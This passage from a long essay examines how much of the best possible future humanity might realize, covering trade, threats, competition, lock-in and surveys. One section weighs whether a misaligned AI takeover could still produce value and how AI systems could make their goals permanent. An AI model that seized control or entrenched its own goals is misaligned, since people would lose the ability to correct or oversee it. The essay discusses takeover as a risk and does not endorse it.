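However, each person would do slightly better by keeping their simulations while everyone else switched, getting 999.999 units from the others' galaxies and 1 from their own. Forethought had hoped that voluntary contracts would solve this problem but now doubts it. One refusal would block a contract that required everyone to sign. If only 90 percent had to sign, people would be tempted to leave it to the others. They might alter their own minds so that they no longer cared about the shared good and nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax people to fund goods they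 vote for.

It also sees promise in a form of acausal cooperation, in which people treat their own choice as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere in the universe will choose. They could then not expect to keep their simulations while the others contributed, but this works only for people who accept an unusual theory of rational choice.

The proposal assumes that people would spend more on the shared good if coordination made it cheaper. Forethought notes that people today rarely change how much they give overall when they learn that a charity does enormous good per dollar. If people set aside a fixed share for good causes, coordination would not increase that share.

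People might also agree on the wrong thing, such as keeping large parts of space as nature reserves, which Forethought counts as worth nothing. Or they might prefer a narrower goal. For example, a nationalist who values benefits to the nation 100 times as much as benefits to the world would rather work with a billion compatriots for the nation than with 10 billion people for the world, because 100 times a billion is more than 10 billion.

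### Threats

Groups that can make binding deals may also be able to make binding threats. One group might commit to creating something a second group abhors unless the second group hands over resources. If the victims give in, they have less to spend on what they value. If they refuse and the first group carries out the threat, it creates something terrible that neither side wanted for its own sake. People with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

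Suppose carried-out threats use 1 percent of all resources and everything else goes to the best use. If good and bad count equally, the future scores 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the threats lower the score by only 2 percentage points, as Forethought calculates. If bad counts 100 times as much as good, the score is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction.

These figures assume that the future would otherwise be nearly ideal. In the example with N = 1,000, supporters of the correct view control only 1 percent of the contested resources, and everyone else's projects are worth nothing. Threats that used another 1 percent of those resources to do equally intense harm would cancel all the value, even if bad counted no more than good.

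Forethought has not studied threats in depth. There is little public work on them, partly because writing about them could encourage them. Existing laws against blackmail and extortion do not cover every threat that would destroy value, and Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether a legal system that reliably covered all such threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone.

### The verdict for each kind of view

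The table shows Forethought's estimates of how likely a mostly-great future is if a minority converges and can trade. The middle column covers the case where carried-out threats take up a small but meaningful share of resources.

| Moral view | Some groups carry out threats | Nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on value, joint aggregation, bad not much weightier than good | Likely | Likely |
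| Ceiling on value, joint aggregation, bad much weightier than good | Unlikely | Likely |
| Ceiling on value, separate aggregation | Unlikely, with a total of zero at best | Likely |
| No ceiling, bad not much weightier than good | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view combines unusually well with others | Unlikely |
| No ceiling, bad much weightier than good | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Trade works well for views that put an upper limit on value because their supporters need little. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone who wants only their own part of the universe to be as they like and the rest to be free of anything repugnant. Such a person could reasonably hope for a great future through trade, even if people with other values controlled almost everything.

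The entry for separate aggregation without threats looks too optimistic. On such a view, a single bad star can remove most of the value, so people would also have to prevent almost all suffering from causes other than threats. A view that puts a ceiling on the value of the whole universe is linear in practice, so it belongs with the views that have no ceiling.

These verdicts also assume that society permits the necessary deals. A majority could vote to ban something that a minority values enormously. If only a few people hold power, the correct view may have no supporters among them. The timing of the bargain matters too. People who are not yet rich might settle for a comfortable life and let others have the distant galaxies. Once they had everything they needed, they would want more galaxies themselves and be much harder to satisfy.

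### If nobody aims at the best

The world is far richer than it was a few centuries ago, though few people have tried to make the whole world rich. People who wanted wealth for themselves and their families got it by working and trading with one another. Wellbeing might rise in a similar way if people learned what was best for themselves and pursued it.

Forethought describes two assumptions under which people acting out of pure self-interest might produce a future close to the one perfect altruists would choose. The first is that a future's value is the total wellbeing of everyone in it. The second is that people can directly perceive how good an experience is, much as they cannot mistake intense pain for anything else. Self-interested people who explored new experiences would then tend to settle on the same excellent ones.

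Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in both assumptions but think no one should be confident in either. Even if both are true, the best experiences may be so alien that no human could have them and remain the same person, just as a bat could not know what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. Self-interested people would have no reason to create beings who could have those experiences, or to create more happy lives than suited them, and they might create miserable servants. People might stop caring about personal identity after enough reflection, but then they would no longer be self-interested in the ordinary sense.

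Some goods, such as knowledge, life and great feats of engineering, may also be valuable in themselves while being useful for almost any purpose. Any ambitious civilization would produce some of each. But a civilization that wanted knowledge only as a tool would stop well short of the ideal amount, just as someone who reads to be well informed buys far fewer books than someone who wants to own as many as possible. Forethought concludes that such goods could make the future very good in absolute terms, but probably not mostly great.

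The contribution of self-interest is also the main uncertainty in the N = 1,000 example, where it could raise the value of the future from 1 percent to about 6 percent. Christiano thinks it contributes very little. He expects altruists to produce most of the value even if they control only 1 percent of resources, which requires everyone else's resources to do less than about a hundredth as much good per unit. He argues that self-interested people have little reason to create large populations or to ensure that new generations are capable of happiness. The future could fill with machines that feel nothing, or with minds that crave survival but never experience joy, and self-interest would not lead those minds to change. Christiano grants that his argument may not persuade people who think productive beings are valuable whether or not they are happy.

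## Futures shaped by competition or settled early

Moral agreement and trade can improve the future only if people's choices determine what happens. Competition could take away that control by rewarding whoever puts the most into growth and rivalry. A dictator, a founding treaty or a powerful AI system could also settle so much that later generations have little left to choose.

### Outcomes that nobody chose

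Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than the hunter-gatherers they displaced. But farming produced more food on the same land, so farming groups were larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across continents, so they could not have stopped the change even if almost everyone had disliked it.

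In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses this history to introduce the idea of an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future could be good or bad. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone a little disappointed, and competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

Digital workers could go through a similar process much faster. Suppose firms run many slightly different copies. Copies that concentrate better, or fear failure more, earn their owners more money. Other firms must use similar copies or lose customers, and the next round of copying starts from the most profitable ones. After enough rounds, the workers may want little besides work. If digital minds also make society's main decisions by then, a later chance to stop competing will not reverse the change, because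 competition will already have altered what the decision-makers want. Assadi borrows an extreme version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which digital minds lose conscious experience altogether because it does not help them compete.

The present seems to contradict this picture. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although looser rules would probably make their economies more competitive. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom from competitive pressure may not last. First, technology now changes too fast for the practices best suited to one era to take over before the next begins, but they would have time if progress slowed. Second, average wealth is now far above subsistence, but population growth could eventually use up the surplus if there is a limit to how much wealth people can get from fixed resources.

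In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the competitiveness of human labour from that of human values. He expects machines to outdo biological humans at almost every job. But people could still own machines that pursue what people care about, just as parents can hire a guard to protect their children even if they would be bad guards themselves. He sees a harder problem in the possibility that these machines might lose to equally capable machines whose goals are better suited to winning. Many people who read papers such as *Gradual Disempowerment* worry that something could still go badly wrong after AI systems reliably do what their owners want. Carlsmith thinks competition between values is the clearest way to express that worry.

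Some races hurt everyone involved. Two civilizations might burn vast resources racing each other to settle galaxies a little sooner, though both would prefer to slow down. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology for making binding agreements would prevent many such races. He worries more about rivals he calls locusts, which have no wish to slow down because, as he imagines them, they want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Even an AI system that wanted only paperclips would agree not to do this, since it needs the galaxy to make paperclips, but locusts would not.

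Good values could also be a handicap against less extreme rivals. People who refuse to lie or cause suffering have fewer ways to win. They may also have to protect frail biological humans, take time to consider whether they are making a mistake, and spend resources making sure their successors share their values. Carlsmith admits that he picked locusts to suit the argument, and that real competition may never produce them in pure form. But he thinks competition pushes in that direction, because anyone who starts to want power for its own sake may gain a small advantage.

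### What competing costs

A simple model shows how much value competition could remove. Let c be the share of resources that goes to competing, e the value per unit of everything else, and k the value per unit of the resources spent on competing, with e and k measured against the best possible use. On a linear view,

value = (1 − c) × e + c × k

Suppose e is 0.1, so that without competition the future would be worth the top of MacAskill's range.

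| Share spent on competing | Value if k is 0 | Value if k is 0.02 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.084 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.028 |
| 99% | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Approaching 100% | 0 | 0.02 |

If competing always takes a fifth of resources and produces nothing of value, the future loses a fifth of its value, which still leaves it within MacAskill's range. If the share spent on competing keeps growing, the future's value tends to zero. Population growth could drive that share up. If a world has 1,000 units of resources and each worker needs 1 unit to stay in business, 100 workers leave 90 percent of the resources free for other purposes, 900 workers leave 10 percent, and 1,000 workers leave none.

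In a case Assadi describes, the share approaches 100 percent. As an uncoordinated civilization spreads through space, settlers who use resources for anything except reproducing and claiming more territory gradually lose out to settlers who do nothing else. Carlsmith's pure locusts behave the same way. In his other kind of race, the share is high only until the rivals make a deal. Neither Assadi nor Carlsmith gives a number for c or k in these scenarios.

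When nearly everything goes to competing, k determines the value of the future, and writers disagree about what k would be. Carlsmith thinks a world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds. They would need great intelligence to build spaceships and outwit their rivals, and any mind clever enough to model itself and its surroundings may be conscious. He thinks pleasure is less likely than consciousness to accompany intelligence. Cooperation between equals might survive, but kindness to the weak probably would not. Different strategies might coexist in a changing ecosystem, so the result would at least be varied, and he suggests that people might feel about it as they now feel about nature. Still, he would not risk such a world, because it could plausibly be very bad. If competing caused suffering and k were −0.02, the future in the example would become worse than extinction once the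 share going to competing passed about 83 percent.

The model would give very different results on a moral view with a low ceiling on value. A civilization that filled 10²² stars could use 99.99 percent of them for rivalry and still have 10¹⁸ left for happy societies, and one such society is enough to score 0.8. Competition would threaten such a future only if it consumed nearly all the resources or created serious suffering.

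### Whether patient people win

Competition favors groups whose wealth grows fastest, but groups with good values can grow their wealth too. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn 5 percent a year. The first reinvests everything. The second spends a tenth of its income on things it values, so its wealth grows by 4.5 percent a year. After a century the second group owns 38 percent of the total, and after a thousand years it owns less than 1 percent. If it had also reinvested everything until then, it would still own half and could spend that wealth on whatever it liked.

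Carlsmith takes the term "strategy-stealing assumption" from Paul Christiano and uses it for the idea that people with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano argues that selection favours patience, not selfishness as such. Anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and resist predators, whether they want to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of themselves. Patient investors end up richer, and people who care about the society of the next century use their political influence to shape it instead of to win today's disputes.

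History has not looked much like this. Christiano says this is because animals rarely plan far ahead and children inherit their parents' values very imperfectly. Organizations also have trouble preserving their values. A foundation that wants to last must keep hiring, and each new employee shifts its values slightly towards those of the general population. He thinks machine intelligence could remove these obstacles by letting each generation specify the values of the next.

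The savers must then keep their values for as long as they keep their money. If they have a 0.1 percent chance of losing their values each year, their chance of keeping them for a thousand years is 37 percent. If the annual risk is 1 percent, that chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. *Should we expect the future to be good?* points out that Christiano implicitly assumes that the present generation will create the next one and guide it by its own values.

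A reader of *Why might the future be good?* made the related objection that the stable, far-sighted systems people can build in time may be too inefficient to survive competition with less careful designs. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence and that he had not addressed this. He thought people would probably handle the problem, with a probability above 50 percent but below 90. He expected rivals who cannot plan for the future to lose in the long run, unless they first won an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else.

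#### A race with an end

In a race to settle space, a small disadvantage may not have time to grow. If carrying instructions to later build happy societies slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind one without them after 10 billion light-years. If there were always more galaxies to claim, the faster probes would eventually take nearly all of them. But the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach, so the race has to end. People with good values could travel as fast as everyone else and start creating value once there was nothing left to claim.

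They would also need to hold on to what they had claimed. Whoever reaches a galaxy first may be able to defend it with few resources, because an attacker has to carry weapons across enormous distances. Distance once protected hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, whom Assadi mentions and whom no farming society could reach until ships improved. But the most efficient structures in space might be large and easy to hit.

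A commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated perhaps an 80 percent chance that defence has the advantage in space, and concluded that leaving locusts alone might lose about 20 percent of the value. This assumes that locusts do no harm if defence has the advantage and destroy all value otherwise. If F would otherwise be 0.1, this loss would reduce it to 0.08. Carlsmith is wary of how confidently people tell him that defence will win.

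The same commenter named two other dangers that, without serious precautions, could destroy about as much value as locusts do. One is a rush to launch probes, which would favour people who don't stop to reflect. The other is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. If a group with few resources could trigger it, patient savers would be safe only if someone policed every settled region.

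### Three ways to stop the pressure

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that help people compete but that nobody wants, or independent powers could agree to avoid them. If neither happens, a strong advantage for defence could let each community ignore its rivals. Assadi thinks it is hard to see how anyone could prevent an evolutionary future without at least one of these. If that is right, then

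P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

The product is a lower bound because the conditions might exist and still fail to prevent an evolutionary future. For example, a world government might be too weak to ban the practices that matter. Assadi gives no probabilities. If the three probabilities were 70, 50 and 40 percent, the chance of an evolutionary future would be at least 14 percent, assuming that humanity neither dies out nor loses power to uncontrolled AI first.

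He concludes that people can dismiss an evolutionary future only if they hold several specific beliefs with high confidence. How confident they must be depends on what counts as dismissing it. Someone who thinks each of three safeguards is 80 percent likely to appear if the ones before it have not gets a lower bound of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, on the probability of an evolutionary future. Eighty percent is not extreme confidence in any one safeguard, though it is a lot to expect of all three.

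Future technology could help with coordination, but Assadi doubts that anyone can be sure it will. Two countries may agree that the first has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and both may prefer to split the disputed territory 60–40 without fighting. But the second will refuse if it fears that the first, made stronger by its 60 percent, will come back for the rest. To secure the deal, the two could put large sums into escrow or build robots together to enforce it.

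They would then have to trust the robots. A 2015 programming contest asked for code that appeared to check honestly whether an object was a nuclear weapon but secretly approved fakes, so that a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. The winner changed how many bytes of data the program analysed, which let an object with very little fissile material pass. Some people expect advanced AI systems to avoid such tricks by showing each other their code. Assadi replies that if these systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more about each other from their code than people now learn about each other from brain scans.

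The same arithmetic shows roughly how much competition could lower F. If evolutionary futures are worth nothing and make up 14 percent of surviving futures, and all the others average 0.1, F is 0.086. If the others averaged 0.8, evolutionary futures would have to make up about 90 percent of the total to bring F down to 0.08. So anyone who attributes most of MacAskill's shortfall to competition must assume that evolutionary futures are the normal outcome. Assadi says only that it would be a serious mistake to rule out such a future, and leaves its value to later work.

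### How AI could make an arrangement last

People can also escape competition by settling matters before it has much effect. Past rulers and founders have tried this, but they died, their successors disagreed with them, and later readers argued about what their documents meant.

AI might remove each of these obstacles. Assadi considers systems that can do nearly all human work, make society's main decisions, and enforce its laws. They need not age or die. Their designers could store a detailed account of the values the systems should uphold, keep many copies, and use error correction to repair damaged ones. The systems could interpret those values in new situations, which a written constitution cannot do. If their goals began to drift, someone could restore an earlier version. Medicine might have a similar effect if it let leaders live and rule indefinitely.

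In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the fourth essay in his series, MacAskill argues that long-lasting effects of this kind are likely to arise soon. He divides the mechanisms into those that give people greater control over the future and those that reduce disruption. An arrangement that is temporary at first can become permanent. For example, a government that stays in power for a century, and in that time develops the means to last another thousand years, may never lose control. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

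Assadi makes all this conditional on AI systems whose goals stay the same or can be restored, and he gives no probability that anyone will build them. Carlsmith is unsure that lasting control is possible. Whoever is in charge would have to foresee outside shocks and prevent internal rivalries while letting people learn and change their minds. Firms, officials and ideas compete within any large society, and it is hard to know which of these contests a government would have to stop.

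A world government might also decay from within once it had no rivals to keep it competent, a worry Assadi attributes to the economist Robin Hanson. Assadi also quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a lack of rivals could instead help a global dictatorship last. With no foreign countries for comparison, its leaders could let the economy and science stagnate without falling behind, and stagnation might keep them in power because a rule of avoiding all change is easy to follow.

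### Who does the settling

Suppose one person in a thousand holds the correct moral view and chance alone decides who gets power. A single ruler would have a 0.1 percent chance of holding that view. A council of ten would have a 1 percent chance of including someone who does, and a council of a thousand would have a 63 percent chance. A council of ten thousand would almost certainly include several.

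How much the concentration of power matters depends on the theory of value. If value has a low upper limit, one supporter of the correct view with a small share of resources may be enough to secure most of it through trade, so a broad coalition is far better than a dictator. If value is linear in resources and there are no gains from trade, supporters of the correct view control 0.1 percent of resources in expectation, whatever the size of the group in power. Concentrating power then makes the outcome riskier without changing its expected value. On a linear view, a narrow group is therefore worse only if it blocks good trades or if the people who seize power have worse values than average.

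The second condition may often hold. People who take power by force have shown that they will use methods many others would refuse to use. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why people with correct moral views would be more likely to win a contest of force, and they expect the future to have low value if such a contest replaces trade and compromise. On some moral views, the way a ruler gained power also counts against the result. MacAskill counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome, so someone could hold that even a benevolent dictator's achievements could never amount to a near-best future.

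A broad coalition can still lock in a mistake. If nearly all the negotiators think that digital minds have no moral standing, a widely supported treaty could permanently fix their status as property. Later generations might find such a treaty harder to change than a dictator's decree, because so many parties would have to agree.

### Whether AI control would be worth less

A misaligned AI system that took over could make its goals permanent by the same methods as a human government. MacAskill usually treats such a takeover as worth roughly nothing, but he and Moorhouse allow that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if the systems converged on the correct moral view and wanted to act on it.

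Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1 and human control leads to a future worth 0.1 on average. If an AI takeover has a 2 percent chance of producing the best feasible future and otherwise produces nothing of value, it is worth 0.02 on average, a fifth as much as human control. If human control were worth 0.5, the takeover would be worth only a twenty-fifth as much. People who are pessimistic about humanity's prospects therefore have less reason to treat AI control as a total loss, but only if they believe AI systems have some real chance of producing a good future.

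One argument for human control is that people share a biology and therefore much of what they care about. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano accepts that all his values depend on accidents of history, but he is happier with those that come from his biology than with those from his childhood. Someone who feels this way has reason to prefer almost any human's values to those of a machine with a very different origin. However, an AI system trained on human writing might pick up some human values.

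Consciousness may matter even more. A selfish human ruler would probably still want some conscious people around, whereas AI systems that feel nothing might not. Carlsmith's suggestion that consciousness may come with any intelligent, self-reflective mind weakens this argument. If he is right, a civilization of machines would contain at least some experiences, though they might be unhappy.

Human control has dangers too. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* gives a probability of about 70 percent that humans or their descendants will cause more suffering than they reduce if they colonize space. The estimate leaves out happiness and the effects of compromise, so it does not imply that such a future would be worse than extinction. It also does not show that AI control would be better than human control. According to the paper, an advanced AI might run huge numbers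 of subroutines similar enough to the pain programs in human brains to suffer, and concern for profit and power might outweigh pity.

How AI systems come to power could also affect how much value the future realizes. If many AI firms and systems compete for decades before one of them takes control, the winner's goals may have shifted towards whatever helps it win. An early takeover would leave less time for that shift, but the winner would keep any goals its designers had given it by mistake.

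### Settling early or waiting

Locking in good institutions soon could guard against competition, but the risk of moral error is a reason to wait. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require substantial control over competition, at least to keep locust-like values from gaining power. He also finds the necessary measures frightening. They could include limits on reproduction, technology, military power and the settlement of space, and a ban on creating minds with certain values. People who call for such control usually picture their favourite version of it, but they may get an incompetent or totalitarian one instead.

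Limiting competition may not work if other civilizations have not done the same. A listener asked Carlsmith what would happen if a civilization that had limited competition to stay good met power-seeking aliens that had not. He agreed that the civilization would lose or get drawn into an arms race, but he guessed that life is so rare that no other civilization is within reach.

Some invented numbers show what the choice between settling and waiting depends on. Suppose that fixing today's values forever would produce a future worth 0.02, while five centuries of open reflection would raise that to 0.3. In each century of waiting there is some chance that competition or a seizure of power will end the openness and leave a future worth 0.01. If that chance is 10 percent, the openness survives all five centuries with probability 0.59, and waiting is worth

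0.59 × 0.3 + 0.41 × 0.01 ≈ 0.18

That is nine times as much as settling now. If the risk is 50 percent per century, waiting is worth about 0.019 and settling now is slightly better. If reflection would raise the value only to 0.03, waiting is worth about 0.022 even at the lower risk, so waiting gains little. The decision therefore depends as much on whether reflection improves people's values as on how dangerous waiting is.

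In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill proposes that people aim for what he calls viatopia rather than try to settle the final outcome now. Viatopia is a halfway stage from which society is in a good position to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares society to lost travellers who do not know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

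He contrasts the idea with two others. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but past utopias often look dreadful to later generations, and he expects those designed today to fare no better. Advocates of what the futurist Kevin Kelly called protopianism solve the most urgent problems one at a time. Forethought considers this insufficient when AI creates many huge problems at once, because people need a larger goal to decide whether, for example, to speed up AI to advance medicine or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

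A viatopia, MacAskill's term for a society well placed to steer towards a good future, might have material abundance, scientific knowledge, low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and to avoid war. MacAskill compares these to what the philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want. He would add conditions that help a society choose well, such as keeping many options open, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time. One possible form of viatopia is the long reflection, an idea he and Toby Ord have promoted. It would be a stable period, safe from disaster, in which people worked out what the best society would be. With AI doing much of the thinking, it might not take many years.

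Viatopia is defined as a society whose expected value is at least 50 percent of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If MacAskill is right that F is now 5 to 10 percent, reaching viatopia would multiply the expected value of a surviving future by at least five. He gives no probability of society doing so.

The 50 percent threshold is hard to reach with the features he lists, which he calls provisional. Suppose a rich, peaceful and thoughtful society will end up with either the best feasible future or a worthless one. It is a viatopia only if the best future is at least as likely. But he and Moorhouse think a mostly-great future is unlikely on linear views, even if people can trade and nobody carries out threats. On those views, a society could therefore have every feature on the list and still not be a viatopia.

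One reader of the Forethought essay objected to its talk of what "we" should aim for. The reader wrote that most people are unwilling or unable to discuss the question and that those who do seldom agree, so hoping for consensus is itself a kind of utopianism. MacAskill's list requires enough agreement to keep options open when some people would gain by closing them, though it doesn't require everyone to agree on a destination. Neither locusts nor a group close to seizing power would agree to keep options open.

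Another reader suggested that society should remain a viatopia forever and treat every answer about how to live as provisional, because it might otherwise give up its openness for a vision that only seemed excellent. Permanent openness would guard against that mistake, but someone would have to keep competition in check for as long as it lasted. MacAskill wants viatopian institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. The rules that protected debate would then be locked in, and if those rules gave some beings no voice, the participants might never correct the omission.

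## Whether such estimates can be disciplined

MacAskill puts F at 5 to 10 percent, Forethought also treats 1 percent and 50 percent as reasonable, and someone who expects competition to consume nearly everything could defend a figure near zero. None of them can point to an observation that clearly favours their number. Most of the checks that work for ordinary forecasts fail for F, and hardly anyone has tried the others that might help.

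### Why ordinary checks fail

We can place some trust in a weather forecaster's numbers if it rains on about 30 percent of the days she gives a 30 percent chance of rain. She can build that track record from hundreds of forecasts a year. A forecast of F concerns a future that may last a billion years, so nobody has a track record on similar questions or will have one in time to help.

Even an observer who saw the whole future unfold could not determine F from it, because F is an average over possible futures and only one of them will happen. A future that turned out to be worth 0.02 would be compatible with an F of 0.1 or of 0.01. To score even that one future, the observer would need to know the correct moral view and how well things could have gone.

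Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of similar cases whose outcomes they know. An insurer, for example, can price a new driver's policy by looking at other drivers of the same age. The candidate reference classes for F are past human societies and alien civilizations, but no past society could decide how to use whole galaxies, and nobody has seen an alien civilization. History still provides some evidence, though Anthis found reasons for both optimism and pessimism in it.

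Independent elicitation means asking many informed people separately and comparing their answers. If they used the same scale and their answers ranged from 0.1 to 50 percent, most of the answers would have to be badly wrong. Agreement would not prove them right, because they could share a mistake.

### What surveys have asked

People have tried to discipline estimates of extinction risk. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill cites an extinction risk of about 4 percent from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1 percent from a survey of superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-range questions. He also cites Toby Ord's estimate of 16 percent for all existential risk this century. For F, he cites only his and Moorhouse's arguments.

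Estimates of extinction risk also have problems. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a survey from 2012 to 2014 found that people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 20 percent, while technical researchers put it at around 7 percent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints about one such survey's funding and the framing of its questions. The 75 researchers who answered the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely, and most were very unsure of their own estimates. Still, readers can compare different groups' answers to roughly the same question, which they cannot do for F.

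The closest thing to a survey of lost value is *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021). Rob Bensinger, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked roughly 117 people working on long-term AI risk how likely the overall value of the future was to be "drastically less than it could have been" because of too little technical safety research, and how likely because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted. The 44 people who replied gave median answers of 20 percent for the first cause and 30 percent for the second. Individual answers included 2 percent and 98 percent.

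These are probabilities of a large loss, so converting them into F requires knowing how large the loss would be. One respondent found the wording confusing because it covers both a great future that could have been far greater and the destruction of the world, and answered 20 percent as an attempted compromise. In the comments, Bensinger said he would count losing a tenth of humanity's potential as a large loss, while another reader thought most people would require losing about nine tenths. Bensinger agreed that he should probably have given a threshold.

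Bensinger's comparison also differed from MacAskill's. For the question about safety research, he told respondents to compare the future with an otherwise similar world that put enormous effort into such research, not with a perfect outcome. A respondent who expected the future to be worth only 5 percent of the best feasible one could therefore still answer "very unlikely" if they thought more safety research would not change that.

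Even so, the survey showed that Bensinger had misjudged his colleagues' views. He had predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organizations would give more than a 10 percent chance to something close to his first question. Of the 19 respondents who best fit that description, 11 (58 percent) did. Since an insider was this far off, there is little reason to trust a guess about what a survey of F would find.

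One commenter suggested asking for the expected fraction of the future's value that would be lost, which is close to asking for 1 − F. No published survey seems to have asked this. During a debate week on the Effective Altruism Forum, people discussed whether a surviving future would be good at all. One participant in the *Discussion Thread* thought its value was positive, "but not robustly so", and gave no fraction.

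### A denominator that depends on the estimator

Forethought sets the value of the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile of "your probability distribution over value", so people with different distributions are using different units. This would be a problem for a survey of F, though not for a survey of extinction.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree about 999 in every 1,000 surviving futures and disagree only about the best 1 in 1,000. The table uses the same arbitrary units for both.

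| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---:|---:|
| Value of the worst 90% of futures | 1 | 1 |
| Value of the next 9.9% | 50 | 50 |
| Value of the top 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average value | 5.95 | 6.85 |
| 99.99th percentile | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average as a fraction of the best feasible future | 6.0% | 0.7% |

Ben expects a slightly better future than Ana does but reports a fraction about a ninth as large, so anyone who read only the fractions would think he was more pessimistic than she is.

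A small change in an estimator's probabilities can also make the fraction jump. Suppose Ben comes to give futures worth 1,000 a probability of only 0.011 percent, and gives the rest of the top tenth a value of 50. The 99.99th percentile is still 1,000, and the fraction is 0.6 percent. If he then lowers the probability by two in 100,000, to 0.009 percent, those futures lie beyond the percentile, the best feasible future is worth 50, and the fraction rises twentyfold to 12 percent.

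Real distributions would probably be smoother than this, but people know least about the extreme tail. For instance, Forethought notes that nobody knows how much capability the best possible algorithms could get out of a given amount of computation. If they could get a great deal, the most value a computer could produce is also higher, and the same future realizes a smaller fraction of the attainable value.

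If a far better informed judge set the percentile, as Moorhouse and MacAskill propose, everyone would have the same denominator. But nobody knows what that denominator is, so each person has to guess, and the guess again depends on their beliefs about the tail.

Estimates of the future's expected value would be easier to compare if they were also given in a second unit that people can picture, such as the value of common-sense utopia. In that unit, Ana's estimate in the table would be 5.95 and Ben's 6.85, and a reader could see that they nearly agree. This works only within one moral view, because comparing units across views raises the problem of normalization.

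### Averages over very different worlds

Two people can also report the same F for entirely different reasons. Suppose someone has 10 percent credence that powerful people will come to share good values, in which case F is 0.6. She has 90 percent credence that they won't, in which case F is 0.001. Her overall estimate is

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0609

or about 6 percent. But her median is 0.1 percent, and over 98 percent of the expected value comes from the hopeful world. Neither of the worlds she has in mind is worth anything like 6 percent.

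Someone who was sure that every surviving future would be worth 0.06 would report almost the same number but should respond to quite different evidence. If the first person learned that shared values were only half as likely as she thought, her estimate would fall to about 3 percent. If she learned that the world without them was ten times as good as she thought, her estimate would rise only to about 7 percent. She should therefore spend most of her effort checking her 10 percent probability of shared values.

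Pooling the answers of a panel raises the same difficulty. If one expert says 60 percent and nine say 0.1 percent, the mean is again about 6 percent, the median is 0.1 percent, and the geometric mean is 0.19 percent. The mean is the right choice for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be correct. The median would then be a bad guide to expected value, because it does not reflect how much is at stake if the lone optimist is right.

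Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found a similar problem in estimates of how many alien civilizations exist. Such estimates usually rely on the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets that develop life. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), they object to using a single best guess for each factor, because this treats very uncertain quantities as if they were known.

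"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilization, and each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If each factor is set to its best guess of 0.1, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it contains none is only about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time. The expected number of civilizations is 100 in both cases, since the factors are independent, but using only the best guesses understates the chance of an empty galaxy by more than 42 orders of magnitude.

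Using their own judgements of the real factors, Sandberg and colleagues get a mean of 27 million detectable civilizations in the galaxy and a median of 0.32. On these assumptions there is about an even chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy, although the mean by itself would suggest a crowded one.

An F of 6 percent could likewise be a sound average and still give the wrong impression of what is likely to happen. F is also much harder to estimate than the number of alien civilizations. Astronomers can measure some of the Drake factors and check their estimates against what they see in the sky. When Sandberg and colleagues took into account that no aliens appear to have settled this part of the galaxy, the probability that humanity is alone in the galaxy rose from 52 percent to as much as 99.6 percent. There is no comparable observation for correcting estimates of F, and nobody knows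 how many factors to multiply.

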